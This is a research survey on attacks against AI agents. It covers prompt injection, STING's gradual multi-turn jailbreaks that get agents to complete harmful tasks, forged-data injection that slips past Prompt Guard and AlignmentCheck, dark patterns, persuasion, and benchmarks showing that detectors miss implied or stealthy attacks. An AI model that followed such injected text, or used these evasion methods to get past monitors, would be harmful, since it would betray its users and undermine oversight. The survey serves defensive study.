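The false claims succeeded more often than the instructions against GPT-5 on BrowserUse, but less often against Gemini 2.5 Flash on both programs. If this pattern holds more widely, no wording is best against all agents, and an average over several models could hide large differences in opposite directions. But each figure comes from only 36 runs, and the two versions differ in more than wording. The instructions also included a false reason for ordering more than once, and they counted as successful only if the agent placed exactly three separate orders.

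The context around a malicious text can also affect whether it succeeds. Wang and colleagues tested a negative review meant to make an agent cancel a purchase, and changed only its star rating. With GPT-5, the attack succeeded in 55.6% of runs when the rating was low, matching the text, and in 19.4% when the rating was high. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded in 86.1% of runs with either rating. GPT-5 seems to have checked the text against the rating, but this offers little protection in practice because an attacker who writes a fake review also chooses its rating.

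### Gradual requests

An attacker can also split a goal into several mild-looking requests. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) describes STING, a system that automates this for harmful tasks. One model invents a harmless-looking persona and a plan that divides the task into steps. A second model plays the persona and asks the target agent for one step at a time. Two judges check each reply, one for refusals and the other for whether the agent has completed the step. The second model then rephrases its request or moves on to the next step.

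The tests used 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, each phrased four ways, for a total of 176 prompts. For comparison, Talokar and colleagues gave the agents the original prompts, which state the whole task at once. They also ran X-Teaming, an earlier system that attacks over several turns but was designed for chatbots.

| Model | Single prompt | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans | X-Teaming, up to 5 plans |
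|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |

The scores, out of 100, reflect how many checks the agent's tool use met, such as whether it called the right tools in the right order. Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about twice as high under STING with ten plans as with single prompts, while Gemini 3 Flash scored only 11% higher. The first three models therefore completed about twice as much of the harmful work, but they were not necessarily twice as likely to finish a task.

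Part of the gain may come from extra attempts. STING tried up to ten plans for each prompt, with up to ten turns per plan, and kept the best score, while the comparison used each original prompt once. Repetition alone can produce large gains. If a single attempt had a 10% chance of success, then ten independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

Scores were about 9% lower on average with five plans than with ten, so the last five plans added fairly little. This comparison doesn't measure how much the first plan achieved.

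Talokar and colleagues define a measure that could help answer it. Let S be the number of the first plan that works on a given harmful task. The discovery function is the probability that at least one of the first s plans works:

Dis(s) = Pr(S ≤ s).

Restricted mean jailbreak discovery is the sum of Dis(s) over the whole budget, and it is higher when attacks succeed earlier. With a budget of ten plans, a task adds 10 to the sum if the first plan succeeds and 1 if only the tenth does (before averaging over tasks). Comparing Dis(1) with the success rate of a single prompt under the same criterion would remove the advantage of repeated attempts.

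Spreading an attack over several turns does not by itself make it more successful. X-Teaming had the same tools and up to five plans, yet it scored lower than single prompts on every model. STING's plans consist of steps that the agent can carry out with its tools, which may matter more than the number of turns.

Other changes of form made little difference. Prompts that named the tools to use scored 8.5% higher on average under STING than prompts that did not, but for each model the difference was smaller than the margin of error. The same plans were not consistently more or less successful when carried out in six languages other than English.

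As with the employee who narrows the printer criteria, the manipulator here is the user, not a third party. The employee is entitled to give the agent instructions, so a rule to ignore commands from untrusted sources would not stop the scheme. The employee can also read each answer and change course after a refusal, as STING does, while the seller has to write the page in advance and usually never sees how the agent responds. An agent that falls for the seller's page fails its user, whereas one that falls for STING helps its user with something it should refuse to do.

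Checking messages one at a time did little against STING. Talokar and colleagues screened each user message with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a classifier for injections and attempts to bypass safety training. In English, this lowered Qwen3-Next's score by 3.8%, while a safety instruction in the agent's system prompt lowered it by 38.9%.

In a small test by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, gradual attacks succeeded less often than direct ones. They asked Qwen3-4B a harmless question, then made the attack in softer wording. This succeeded in 62 of 360 cases (17.2%), compared with 28% for direct attacks in a single message. The wording and the number of turns changed together, so the lower rate could be due to either. One harmless opening question is also a much weaker build-up than STING's plans.

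### Separating wording from relevance

The evidence that attacks do better when they are close to the agent's task is much stronger than the evidence that subtle wording helps on its own. In StakeBench, changing the product's category moved the success rate by 40 points or more on both programs, with the same kind of attack and action. By contrast, the implicit attack in the skill-selection experiment did slightly worse than the explicit one, and in the competition, attacks embedded in legitimate content had no advantage over open overrides. The false claims about fulfilment are the main exception, but they helped against only one of the four agents.

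Relevance doesn't explain STING's gains, because the user asks for the harmful task in both conditions. The gains could come from making each step look harmless, from using smaller steps, or from making more attempts.

An experiment that crosses wording with relevance could separate their effects. It would need two user tasks, such as buying a printer and booking a hotel, and two attacker goals, such as selling a particular printer and filling a particular hotel. Each goal is relevant to one task but not the other, so the relevant and irrelevant conditions would contain the same goals, and neither would have more harmful ones. Researchers would write each goal as an open command and as a disguised instruction, and run every version with both tasks. They would also run each task with neutral text as a baseline.

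Let p be the success rate after subtracting this baseline. The effect of the disguise is then

- close goals: p(disguised, close) − p(open, close)
- distant goals: p(disguised, distant) − p(open, distant)

If disguise itself helps, disguised instructions should succeed more often than overt ones for both close and distant goals. If it helps only by making an instruction look like part of the job, they should succeed more often for close goals and about equally often for distant ones. The effect of relevance is the difference in success rate between close and distant goals with the same wording.

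Everything else would have to be the same in every condition, including the model, the length and position of the text, the number of attempts and how much freedom the user gives the agent. Both wordings should also be refined equally, unlike the two texts in the memory study. And the agent has to reach the text. When Wang and colleagues started BrowserUse at the injected text, a purchase attack succeeded in 97.2% of runs, compared with 70.8% when the agent started from the shop's homepage. They attribute the gap mainly to runs that went wrong before the agent reached the text.

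The number of runs needed depends on the expected size of the effect. About 20 independent runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 70% at the usual 5% significance level. For rates of 25% and 30%, it takes about 1,250. With 36 or 72 runs per condition, StakeBench can therefore detect large effects of relevance but would usually miss a modest effect of wording.

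The hardest condition to create is a disguised instruction whose goal is far from the user's task. For example, a hotel's booking procedure looks out of place on a printer shop's page, which weakens the disguise. One solution is to put all the texts in a document that could plausibly contain any of them, such as a company newsletter with offers on both office equipment and travel. People who do not know the user's task could then rate how much each text reads like a command, which would show whether the disguised versions differ from the open ones in wording alone.

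## Manipulation without any instruction

An attacker can manipulate an agent without giving it any instruction by changing what it believes or which options it sees. The agent still pursues the user's goal but ends up serving the attacker's. Examples include a false claim that a rival has recalled its printers, a checkout page that has already added an expensive warranty to the order (a slanted choice), and many invented happy customers (social pressure).

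A false fact can only mislead an agent that has a reason to use it, so attacks of this kind are usually relevant to the user's task, which gives them an advantage.

### Honest and false text

Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and an email from a supplier states that the supplier now uses a different bank account. If the statement is true, the agent should pay into the new account. If a fraudster wrote it, the same words divert the payment. A content detector that sees only the email has to treat both cases alike. If it flags the email with probability h, then

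detection rate = false-positive rate = h.

Raising h catches more fraud, but it also flags more honest suppliers at the same rate. A more capable detector has the same problem, because the text doesn't contain the fact that distinguishes fraudulent suppliers from honest ones.

OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* says that "AI firewalls", which try to sort an agent's inputs into malicious and regular ones, usually miss fully developed attacks. According to OpenAI, spotting these attacks is as hard as spotting a lie, and the filter often lacks the necessary context.

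*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) uses a theory of privacy called contextual integrity to argue more broadly that any fixed rule can fail, because whether an action is appropriate depends on its context. A ban may block legitimate requests, and a permission may let in attackers who invent a context that makes the action look appropriate. For example, a ban on paying into new accounts would leave some honest suppliers unpaid, but a rule that allows such payments when the email quotes a valid order number would also allow payments to any fraudster who has one.

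The paper also reports that injection classifiers were at best slightly better than chance at detecting attacks that manipulated context without the usual vocabulary of injection. Their AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious item higher than a random benign one, ranged from 0.43 to 0.59. Guessing would yield 0.5.

The argument from identical text is conclusive only when the texts are identical. A fraudster has to write a whole email without knowing everything the supplier knows, and may make mistakes that set it apart from an honest one. The invoice total may contradict the order, the email may include nothing to support the change, or the news about the supplier's bank may appear somewhere odd, such as a product review.

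These clues raise suspicion but are rarely conclusive. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 emails about new bank accounts are fraudulent. The invoice total contradicts the order in 12 of the fraudulent emails and 49 of the 980 legitimate ones. A monitor that flags every mismatch catches 60% of the frauds and wrongly flags only 5% of the legitimate emails. But only 12 of its 61 flags (about 20%) are correct, because legitimate emails are so much more common. A flag is therefore enough to justify phoning the supplier, but not rejecting the payment outright.

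Attackers can also remove clues they control, such as a star rating that contradicts a fake review. They will find it much harder to remove a contradiction between an email and the contract in the company's own files, but a monitor can detect that contradiction only if it has access to both. The argument therefore applies much more to monitors that see only the incoming text than to monitors that can check that text against the company's files.

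### Forged data

Some false claims concern the source of the data rather than its content. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make an agent mistake the attacker's text for data it has reason to trust, such as the sender of an email, the author of a comment or the record of what the agent's own tools have returned. In the invoice case, the agent might believe that a stranger's email came from the supplier's address.

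Choi and colleagues define the attack by comparing it with the injection of instructions. Let I be the agent's instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which is really part of U. An injected instruction works if the model responds almost as if A belonged to its instructions:

model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U).

Agent data injection works if the model responds almost as if A belonged to the trusted data:

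model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U).

A plain lie can work without either mistake. An agent can know that the news about the bank account is an unverified claim from an outside email and still believe it. Better separation of trusted from untrusted data could therefore stop forgeries without stopping lies.

In their first experiment, Choi and colleagues gave six models data from tools such as calendars, email and web browsers, and asked them simple questions about it, for example who wrote the first comment. An attack succeeded if the model answered with the attacker's data.

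| Model | Success on structured data | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models correctly answered 81–85% of the questions about structured data and 98–100% of those about web pages, so they could read the data well enough. The attack success rates on web pages are consistent with only 15 attacks per model. With that few attacks, the 95% interval around a rate of 33.3% runs from about 15% to 58%.

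Formatting inconsistencies helped the models resist forgeries in structured data. Forgeries that matched the expected format succeeded 31.3–43.3% of the time, compared with 11.8–20.0% for those that did not. But an attacker who knows the format has no reason to deviate from it.

A second experiment tested whether existing defences stop forged data. Choi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work with email, banking and similar services. They compared 108 attacks that used forged data with the benchmark's 935 existing attacks, which used injected instructions. Without added defences, the forged-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time and the injected-instruction attacks 0.2%.

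Llama Prompt Guard 2, the content detector that did little against STING, flagged 34.9% of the instructions and none of the forged data. With this detector in place, forged data still succeeded 50.0% of the time.

An action monitor called AlignmentCheck, which judges whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, did only slightly better. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a human, but it identified the forged data as the problem in only one of them. It performs poorly because the agent's action in such an attack still fits the request, as when the user asks the agent to pay a supplier and it pays someone it mistakes for the supplier.

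Other defences lowered the success rate of forged data to between 22.2% and 40.7%. Only a strict form of source tracking stopped every attack, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

With Prompt Guard as the monitor, the estimated rate of undetected success, s(1 − d), is 0.491 × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.49 for forged data and 0.002 × (1 − 0.349) ≈ 0.001 for instructions. This assumes that Prompt Guard catches successful instructions as often as failed ones. Most of the gap would exist without Prompt Guard, because GPT-5.2 ignored almost all the instructions.

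The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of leaving out instructions. The 935 instructions came from an existing benchmark, and Choi and colleagues credit the model's training for its resistance to them, whereas their own attacks were new. The forgeries were also more relevant to the user's request, because they changed details of the task, while the instructions tried to replace it with another. New instructions with goals close to the user's request might succeed much more than 0.2% of the time.

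Choi and colleagues also demonstrated their attacks on real products, including Claude in Chrome, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In one demonstration, coding agents asked the user to approve the harmful action, but their explanation relied on the forged data and made the action look safe. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reported problems.

### Persuasion and open commands on the same agents

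The forged data beat the open commands by a wide margin, but ordinary persuasion did not in a test by Microsoft researchers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought meals or building services from businesses represented by other agents. Each customer wanted certain items and amenities, such as live music, at the lowest price. One business at a time could try to attract customers with manipulative text in its description.

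Three of the texts used persuasion. The first cited fake awards and certificates (authority), the second cited made-up popularity and reviews (social proof), and the third warned of contaminated food at competing restaurants (fear of loss). Two were prompt injections. The weaker one ordered agents to choose the business. The stronger one announced an emergency, accused competitors of serious offences and ordered agents not to contact them. The baseline was a neutral description.

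| Model | Effect of persuasion | Effect of prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Practically none | Practically none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little | Some, from the stronger version |
| GPT-4.1 | Little | Little |
| GPT-4o | Disputed | Redirected payments, often all of them |
| GPT-OSS-20b | More payments with authority and social proof | Redirected payments, often all of them |
| Qwen3-4b | More payments with authority and social proof | Redirected payments, often all of them |

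A seventh model, Qwen3-14b, made too few purchases to judge. The results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are uncertain because the published accounts differ. Bansal and colleagues write that persuasion also raised payments from GPT-4o, but Microsoft's summary of the study, *Magentic Marketplace*, names only GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. Bansal and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1 as about as resistant as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a caption in the summary calls it significantly more vulnerable.

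Wherever persuasion and prompt injection clearly differed, prompt injection succeeded more often. The warning about contaminated food and the stronger injection both made false claims about competitors, but only the injection worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its command and fake emergency may explain the difference, but its accusations were also more serious and named a particular competitor.

The persuasive texts were also a weak form of subtle manipulation. They read like loud advertising, and most of their claims had little to do with what the customer wanted. An agent looking for the cheapest restaurant with a certain dish and live music has no reason to care about an award, whereas a false claim that the restaurant has live music would have been relevant to its choice. The experiment therefore shows that irrelevant boasting works poorly on the stronger models, but it does not show that false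 claims about what the customer wants would also work poorly.

This test also had no monitor. A good content detector could reverse the ranking even for GPT-4o, on which nearly all the injections worked.

The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect on the stronger models than persuasion did. Depending on the model and the market, agents accepted the first offer they received in 60–100% of cases and almost never the third. Sonnet 4.5 resisted every manipulative text but accepted the first offer 93.3% of the time in one of the tests Microsoft shows. Taking the first offer does no harm if the offers are equally good, but an agent that doesn't wait cannot notice that a later one is better. A business with worse offers can therefore win by replying faster, without writing anything a content detector would flag.

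Agents that resist these texts may not resist less familiar ones. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues describe Sonnet 4.5 as nearly immune to the earlier injections, but they warn that it is hard to find all of an agent's weaknesses with traditional safety testing. Their follow-up generates many unusual strategies to search for more weaknesses.

### Dark patterns

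Dark patterns are designs that deceive or manipulate the users of a website or app into doing something that benefits its owner or an advertiser. Some rely on false statements, such as an invented shortage, but others involve only the placement of buttons or the number of steps needed to cancel a subscription. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) points out that they can exploit visual prominence and page layout as well as language. A detector that reads only a page's text may therefore miss them.

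*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025), the largest of the studies covered here, tested six web agents on 700 tasks, such as buying a bouquet for less than $30. Of these tasks, 600 were generated and 100 came from real websites. A dark pattern counted as effective if the agent did what the pattern was designed to make it do, even if the agent also completed the user's task. For comparison, 200 people attempted tasks from the same sets without being warned about dark patterns.

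| Dark pattern | Example | Effective on agents | Effective on humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Cancelling is much harder than signing up | 85.7–100% | 44.0% |
| Social proof | Invented testimonials | 60.0–94.1% | 17.7% |
| Urgency | A countdown timer | 50.0–87.5% | 22.7% |
| Sneaking | An item the user must remove from the cart | 50.0–86.2% | 54.5% |
| Forced action | An unnecessary account registration | 45.5–72.2% | 33.8% |
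| Misdirection | A confusingly worded question | 47.4–65.6% | 23.3% |
| All generated tasks | | 59.6–78.5% | 31.0% |
| All tasks from real websites | | 55.0–71.4% | 33.4% |

The ranges cover all six agents. OpenAI's o3 running on BrowserUse was the most resistant, and GPT-4o was the least. Even o3 fell for dark patterns almost twice as often overall as people did on the generated tasks, but sneaking worked slightly less often on o3 (50.0%) than on people (54.5%).

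When Cuvin and colleagues removed the dark patterns from the generated tasks, the agents completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, so the tasks themselves were not too hard. The agents also never ended up with the unwanted outcome, but this result is less informative than it looks, since an agent cannot leave an unwanted extra in its cart if the site never adds one.

The task generator could have inflated the rates, because it used an agent's attempt at each task to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. But patterns from real websites worked almost as well, so this cannot be the main reason the rates were high.

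Social proof had little effect on the stronger models in the Magentic Marketplace, but it worked on Claude Sonnet 4 in 94.1% of attempts in DECEPTICON. Differences between model versions may explain part of this gap, but the user's request probably matters too. The marketplace customers specified what they wanted, whereas one DECEPTICON user asked for "the best" air fryer, which left the agent to look for signs of quality, and real popularity is a reasonable one. Researchers could test whether the request matters by varying how specific it is while keeping the fake testimonials the same.

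#### Larger models and longer reasoning

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to dark patterns. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, the patterns' effectiveness rose from 38.5% on the smallest to 73.7% on the largest. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for up to 16,384 tokens (pieces of words) instead of 256, effectiveness rose from 37.6% to 71.2%, but more reasoning made no difference for o3.

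Part of the increase may have a duller explanation, which is that weak agents often fail before a dark pattern can affect them. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the user's task in only 16.4% of attempts. Even if the agent never both completed the task and fell for the dark pattern, at least

100% − 37.6% − 16.4% = 46.0%

of attempts ended with neither result. With 16,384 tokens, it completed 26.9% of the tasks, and the same calculation gives a minimum of only 1.9%. The low rate with little reasoning may therefore reflect incompetence more than resistance. A fairer comparison would count only the attempts in which the agent reached the dark pattern and was able to avoid it.

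Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning can itself do harm. A pop-up in one task urged the user to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and later chose another product. With about 16,000, it also closed the pop-up, but later took the urgent language as a possible hint that the product was good and bought it. A single example cannot show how common this is.

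All six agents ran on models that now have successors, so current rates may be quite different. More recent work has extended the tests to other kinds of evidence. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark of paired tasks, one with a clean chart and one with a misleading chart. Both versions have the same steps, available actions and scoring, which makes the benchmark a good way to isolate manipulation through evidence.

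#### Warning the agent

Cuvin and colleagues also tested two defences on four of the agents. Describing dark patterns in the agent's prompt made the patterns 12% less effective on average. Having a second model inspect each page and warn the agent about any dark patterns it found made them 28.6% less effective. The agents completed 23.4% of tasks without a defence, 42.6% with the prompt and 58.3% with the second model.

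The second model helped most against urgency, which fell to less than 20% of its original effectiveness, and social proof, which fell to less than half. It did worse than the prompt alone against misdirection. Cuvin and colleagues suggest that urgency and social proof are highly visible, whereas misleading information is hard to tell apart from the rest of the page. This fits the argument about honest and false text, because a monitor can learn to recognise a countdown timer but has few cues for spotting a false statement that looks like an ordinary one.

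Agents sometimes recognised a trick and still fell for it. In one task, a site asked whether the user opposed not allowing it to share personal information. The agent called the question a deceptive double negative, correctly worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", and decided not to share the data, but then answered yes. Errors of this kind were the most common failures that remained once the agents had a defence. *Don't Click That* (2026) instead tries to teach web agents to resist deceptive interfaces themselves.

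## Tests of detectors on explicit and implied attacks

Like the model that warned agents about dark patterns, content detectors do best when an attack has recognisable features. They catch many attacks that contain a suspicious instruction but miss almost all attacks that contain no instruction. Results for disguised instructions depend on the detector and on what else in the text looks wrong.

### How content detectors decide

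The simplest content detector is a language model prompted to look for attacks. The version of PromptArmor that Liu and colleagues tested for *WAInjectBench* prompts GPT-4o to check whether a text contains a prompt injection or a malicious instruction aimed at an AI agent. This method needs no training, and it improves when the underlying model does. But the prompt directs GPT-4o to look for instructions, so the model may miss an attack that contains none, such as a false claim that a rival has recalled its printers.

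A second method fits a simple statistical model to separate the embeddings of malicious texts from those of benign ones, then uses it to classify the printer shop's page. This is fast and takes little compute, but it only measures how closely the page resembles the training examples. If an instruction to buy is worded like ordinary ordering terms, the detector will probably classify it as benign.

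Developers can also fine-tune a language model by training it further on labelled examples until it classifies inputs itself, as with Llama Prompt Guard 2. The fine-tuned model can learn finer cues than a classifier on fixed embeddings, but it also depends on the attacks in its training data.

Known-answer detection, the secret-key check described earlier, tests how a text affects a model rather than what the text looks like. DataSentinel builds on this check by training the detector against a simulated attacker that learns to evade it.

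### Texts with and without instructions

Liu and colleagues tested five such detectors on 991 malicious text segments from earlier attacks on web agents and 2,707 benign segments of the same kinds, such as comments, emails, image captions and interface text. Of the malicious segments, 601 contained explicit instructions and 390 did not. None of the detectors had been trained on attacks against web agents.

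| Malicious text | Segments | PromptArmor | DataSentinel | Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in interface text | 114 | 95.6% | 86.0% | 0% |
| Instructions in web forms | 62 | 91.9% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Instructions in comments and issue reports | 84 | 60.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions in emails and messages | 31 | 54.8% | 38.7% | 0% |
| Instructions in image captions | 94 | 40.4% | 9.6% | 12.8% |
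| Instructions in pop-ups | 216 | 0.9% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Image captions without explicit instructions | 204 | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Web forms without explicit instructions | 186 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The other two detectors, known-answer detection and the embedding classifier, caught none of the 991 segments. A combined detector, which flags a text if any of the five detectors flags it, caught about 48% of the texts with explicit instructions and 4% of those without.

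The two groups come from different mixes of attacks, which could explain part of the gap. But two of the attacks produced both kinds of text, and the gap is just as clear within each of them. Among texts with instructions, PromptArmor caught 40.4% of the image captions and 91.9% of the web forms. It caught none of the captions or forms without instructions.

In one published example without instructions, a caption gives the wrong price for a product. In another, a label marks a form field as the right place for an address. Honest websites use the same label, so, as with the email about a new bank account, a detector cannot identify the attack from the text alone. A rate of zero is therefore partly due to how little information the detectors had. With access to the rest of the page, though, a detector could compare the price in the caption with the listing.

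#### Instructions that detectors missed

The pop-ups are the exception. All 216 contained explicit instructions, yet PromptArmor caught only two and even the combined detector only three. Liu and colleagues explain that auxiliary text in the pop-ups obscured the instructions. The instructions may also have looked ordinary, since the published example tells the reader to click on something, as websites often do.

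The category "with explicit instructions" is therefore broader than overt manipulation. It includes a pop-up with a request to click, and a friendly message in which an apparent colleague asks for the company's bank account number. Both state what the agent should do, but neither claims to override anything. The benchmark mainly separates texts with instructions from texts without them, and some of the texts with instructions are subtle. Detectors' results on texts with instructions range from almost 0 to 100%, perhaps because the detectors respond to signs that an instruction is out of place rather than to instructions as such.

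An attack can be easier to detect in a screenshot than in text. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o screenshots instead of text, it flagged 75.5% of those with malicious pop-ups and 0.3% of benign ones. They attribute this to how the pop-ups change the page's appearance. GPT-4o missed all 500 screenshots from another attack, which changes pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

### Rewritten attacks

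Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of wording more directly. They manually rewrote the malicious comments and issue reports, which originally contained urgent orders, to remove the explicit instructions but keep the attacker's intent. PromptArmor's detection rate fell from 70.2% to 35.7%.

The attack and the intent stayed the same, so this is better evidence about wording than a comparison between different attacks. The test is still small, and with 84 texts the fall amounts to about 29 fewer detections. PromptArmor's detection rate on the original texts also differed by almost ten points between this test and the main one, where it caught only 60.7%. This suggests some caution about the exact size of the drop, though the drop is much larger than that difference.

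The more serious gap is that Liu and colleagues do not report trying the rewritten texts on an agent. An order that turns into a hint may escape the detector and also fail to move the agent. Under the formula for undetected success, s(1 − d), the share of attacks that pass the detector rises from about 30% to 64%. Rewriting therefore helps the attacker only if the new texts succeed at least

0.298 / 0.643 ≈ 46%

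as often as the old ones on an unprotected agent. This assumes that PromptArmor catches successful attacks as often as failed ones. In matched pairs of overt and implied attacks, Pai (2026), in *Blind Spots in the Guard*, found that detection fell sharply for the implied ones on both models tested, while attack success rose on Gemini 2.0 Flash and fell on Llama 3.1 8B.

### Training on known attacks

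Training a detector on an attack it misses can help it catch that attack without helping it catch others. Liu and colleagues trained the embedding classifier on half of the texts from one attack and tested it on the other half and on all the other attacks. After training on the malicious comments and issue reports, it caught 90% of the held-out texts from that attack, up from none before, but 0% of every other attack.

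The classifier had apparently learned what those particular comments looked like. It raised no false alarms, so it was not too cautious in general. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to differences in how each attack is phrased. These differences are a particular problem for detecting subtle attacks, which imitate the text around them. Disguised instructions on a printer shop's page and in a hotel's booking terms might have even less in common than two open commands.

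Lowering the original classifier's alarm threshold would not have helped either. Its AUROC was 0.52, which means it ranked a random malicious text above a random benign one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### False alarms on whole pages

Combining detectors catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The five detectors mostly raised false alarms on different texts, so the combined detector's false-positive rate was almost the sum of their individual rates. Requiring a majority of the detectors to agree removed every false alarm but cut the overall detection rate from 30.8% to 5.9%.

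The earlier calculation gave a false-positive rate of 15.5% for the combined detector on a whole page of average length. The table extends that calculation to the two best individual detectors and to a longer page.

| Detector | False alarms per comment | Per page of average length | Per page with 50 comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 0.25% | 1.7% | 11.8% |
| DataSentinel | 1.99% | 12.6% | 63.4% |
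| All five combined | 2.48% | 15.5% | 71.5% |

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and the data allow a rough check for pages of average length. The benign comments and issue reports consist of 806 segments from 120 pages, so a rate of 2.48% means 20 false alarms. The combined detector would therefore have flagged at most 20 of the 120 pages, or 16.7%, with each false alarm on a different page. The estimate of 15.5% is close to this worst case.

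An agent that uses the combined detector and abandons a page after every false alarm would be nearly useless on long comment threads. PromptArmor does much better, but it calls GPT-4o once for every segment.

### Three degrees of disguise

*WAInjectBench* has two categories of wording, and *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) has three. Explicit attacks use direct commands and well-known trigger phrases. Indirect attacks present the instruction as standard procedure, like the printer shop's ordering terms. Stealth attacks avoid every typical marker of an injection and read like a routine notice. The paper's benchmark, BrowseSafe-Bench, contains 14,719 web pages, about half of them malicious. The researchers based it on content read by a browser agent with millions of users, and had language models write many of the attacks.

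Zhang and colleagues reported balanced accuracy for each style, averaged over more than 20 detectors. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the detection rate and the share of benign pages that the detector does not flag, so guessing yields 50%.

| Style | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Explicit | 84.9% |
| Indirect | 77.1% |
| Stealth | 74.6% |

Balanced accuracy understates the effect of wording because it averages the detection rate with the share of benign pages that pass. Benign pages have no attack style, so that share should be the same in every row, and any difference between rows should come from the detection rate. The gap of 10.3 points in balanced accuracy between explicit and stealth attacks therefore corresponds to a gap of about 20.6 points in the detection rate, and the gap between explicit and indirect attacks corresponds to about 15.6 points.

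Even so, the detectors did not fail as badly as they did in *WAInjectBench*, probably because the stealth attacks still contain conspicuous requests. Zhang and colleagues note that nearly all their attacks involve sending data to the attacker or something similar, often at an address that imitates a legitimate one. The strange address is still visible when the tone is mild. Their published detection prompt includes a stealth attack with such an address as a worked example. False claims about a rival's printers would contain no such clue, and the benchmark provides little evidence of how well detectors would catch them.

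#### Hidden text and harmless distractions

Detectors were better at finding attacks in parts of the page that browsers do not display than in visible text. A person looking at the page could find only the visible attacks, but detectors that read the page's code can find both. Zhang and colleagues inserted the hidden attacks directly, but used a language model to work the visible ones into existing passages. The visible attacks therefore also matched the surrounding text better, which may be why they were harder to find.

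Harmless web pages also contain hidden fields, code comments and requests that look a little like injections. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, detectors' average balanced accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages with none of these harmless elements to 81.2% on pages with three, then stayed between about 79% and 83% on pages with more. They conclude that many detectors mistake the structure of a complicated page for malicious intent. The averages do not show how much of the fall came from false alarms and how much from missed attacks. Either would be a problem, because few real pages are free of such elements.

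#### Large and small detectors

The individual detectors differed far more than the styles did. The false-positive rates below are calculated from the published detection rates and balanced accuracies.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 22.1% | under 1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B, medium reasoning) | 66.4% | under 1% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 79.2% | about 6% |
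| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (longest reasoning) | 80.1% | about 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (no reasoning) | 86.6% | about 27% |
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | about 2% |

BrowseSafe, Zhang and colleagues' own detector, is a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on data from the same benchmark. This gave it an advantage, and the researchers say most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training. Sonnet 4.5 refused to judge 669 of the 3,680 test pages, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. It also took 23 to 36 seconds per page, which is too slow for most browsing, while BrowseSafe took less than a second.

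BrowseSafe handled unfamiliar attacks much better than the embedding classifier. Zhang and colleagues retrained it several times, leaving out one kind of data each time, and measured F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. F1 was 0.905 with ordinary training, 0.863 on attack types left out of training and 0.788 on placements left out of training. So training on varied attacks helps the detector catch new ones, at least those with similar goals. The researchers also found that the detector memorised common attack vocabulary unless its training data included harmless pages that resembled attacks.

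### Newer detectors

The models in these two tests are now old. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested current ones on a larger benchmark of 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are the same except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't score well just because malicious and benign pages cover different topics. Most of the injections come from live websites, and the researchers rewrote the surrounding pages to protect privacy.

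The table shows results for pages in HTML, the code behind a web page. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracies and false-positive rates.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
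| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
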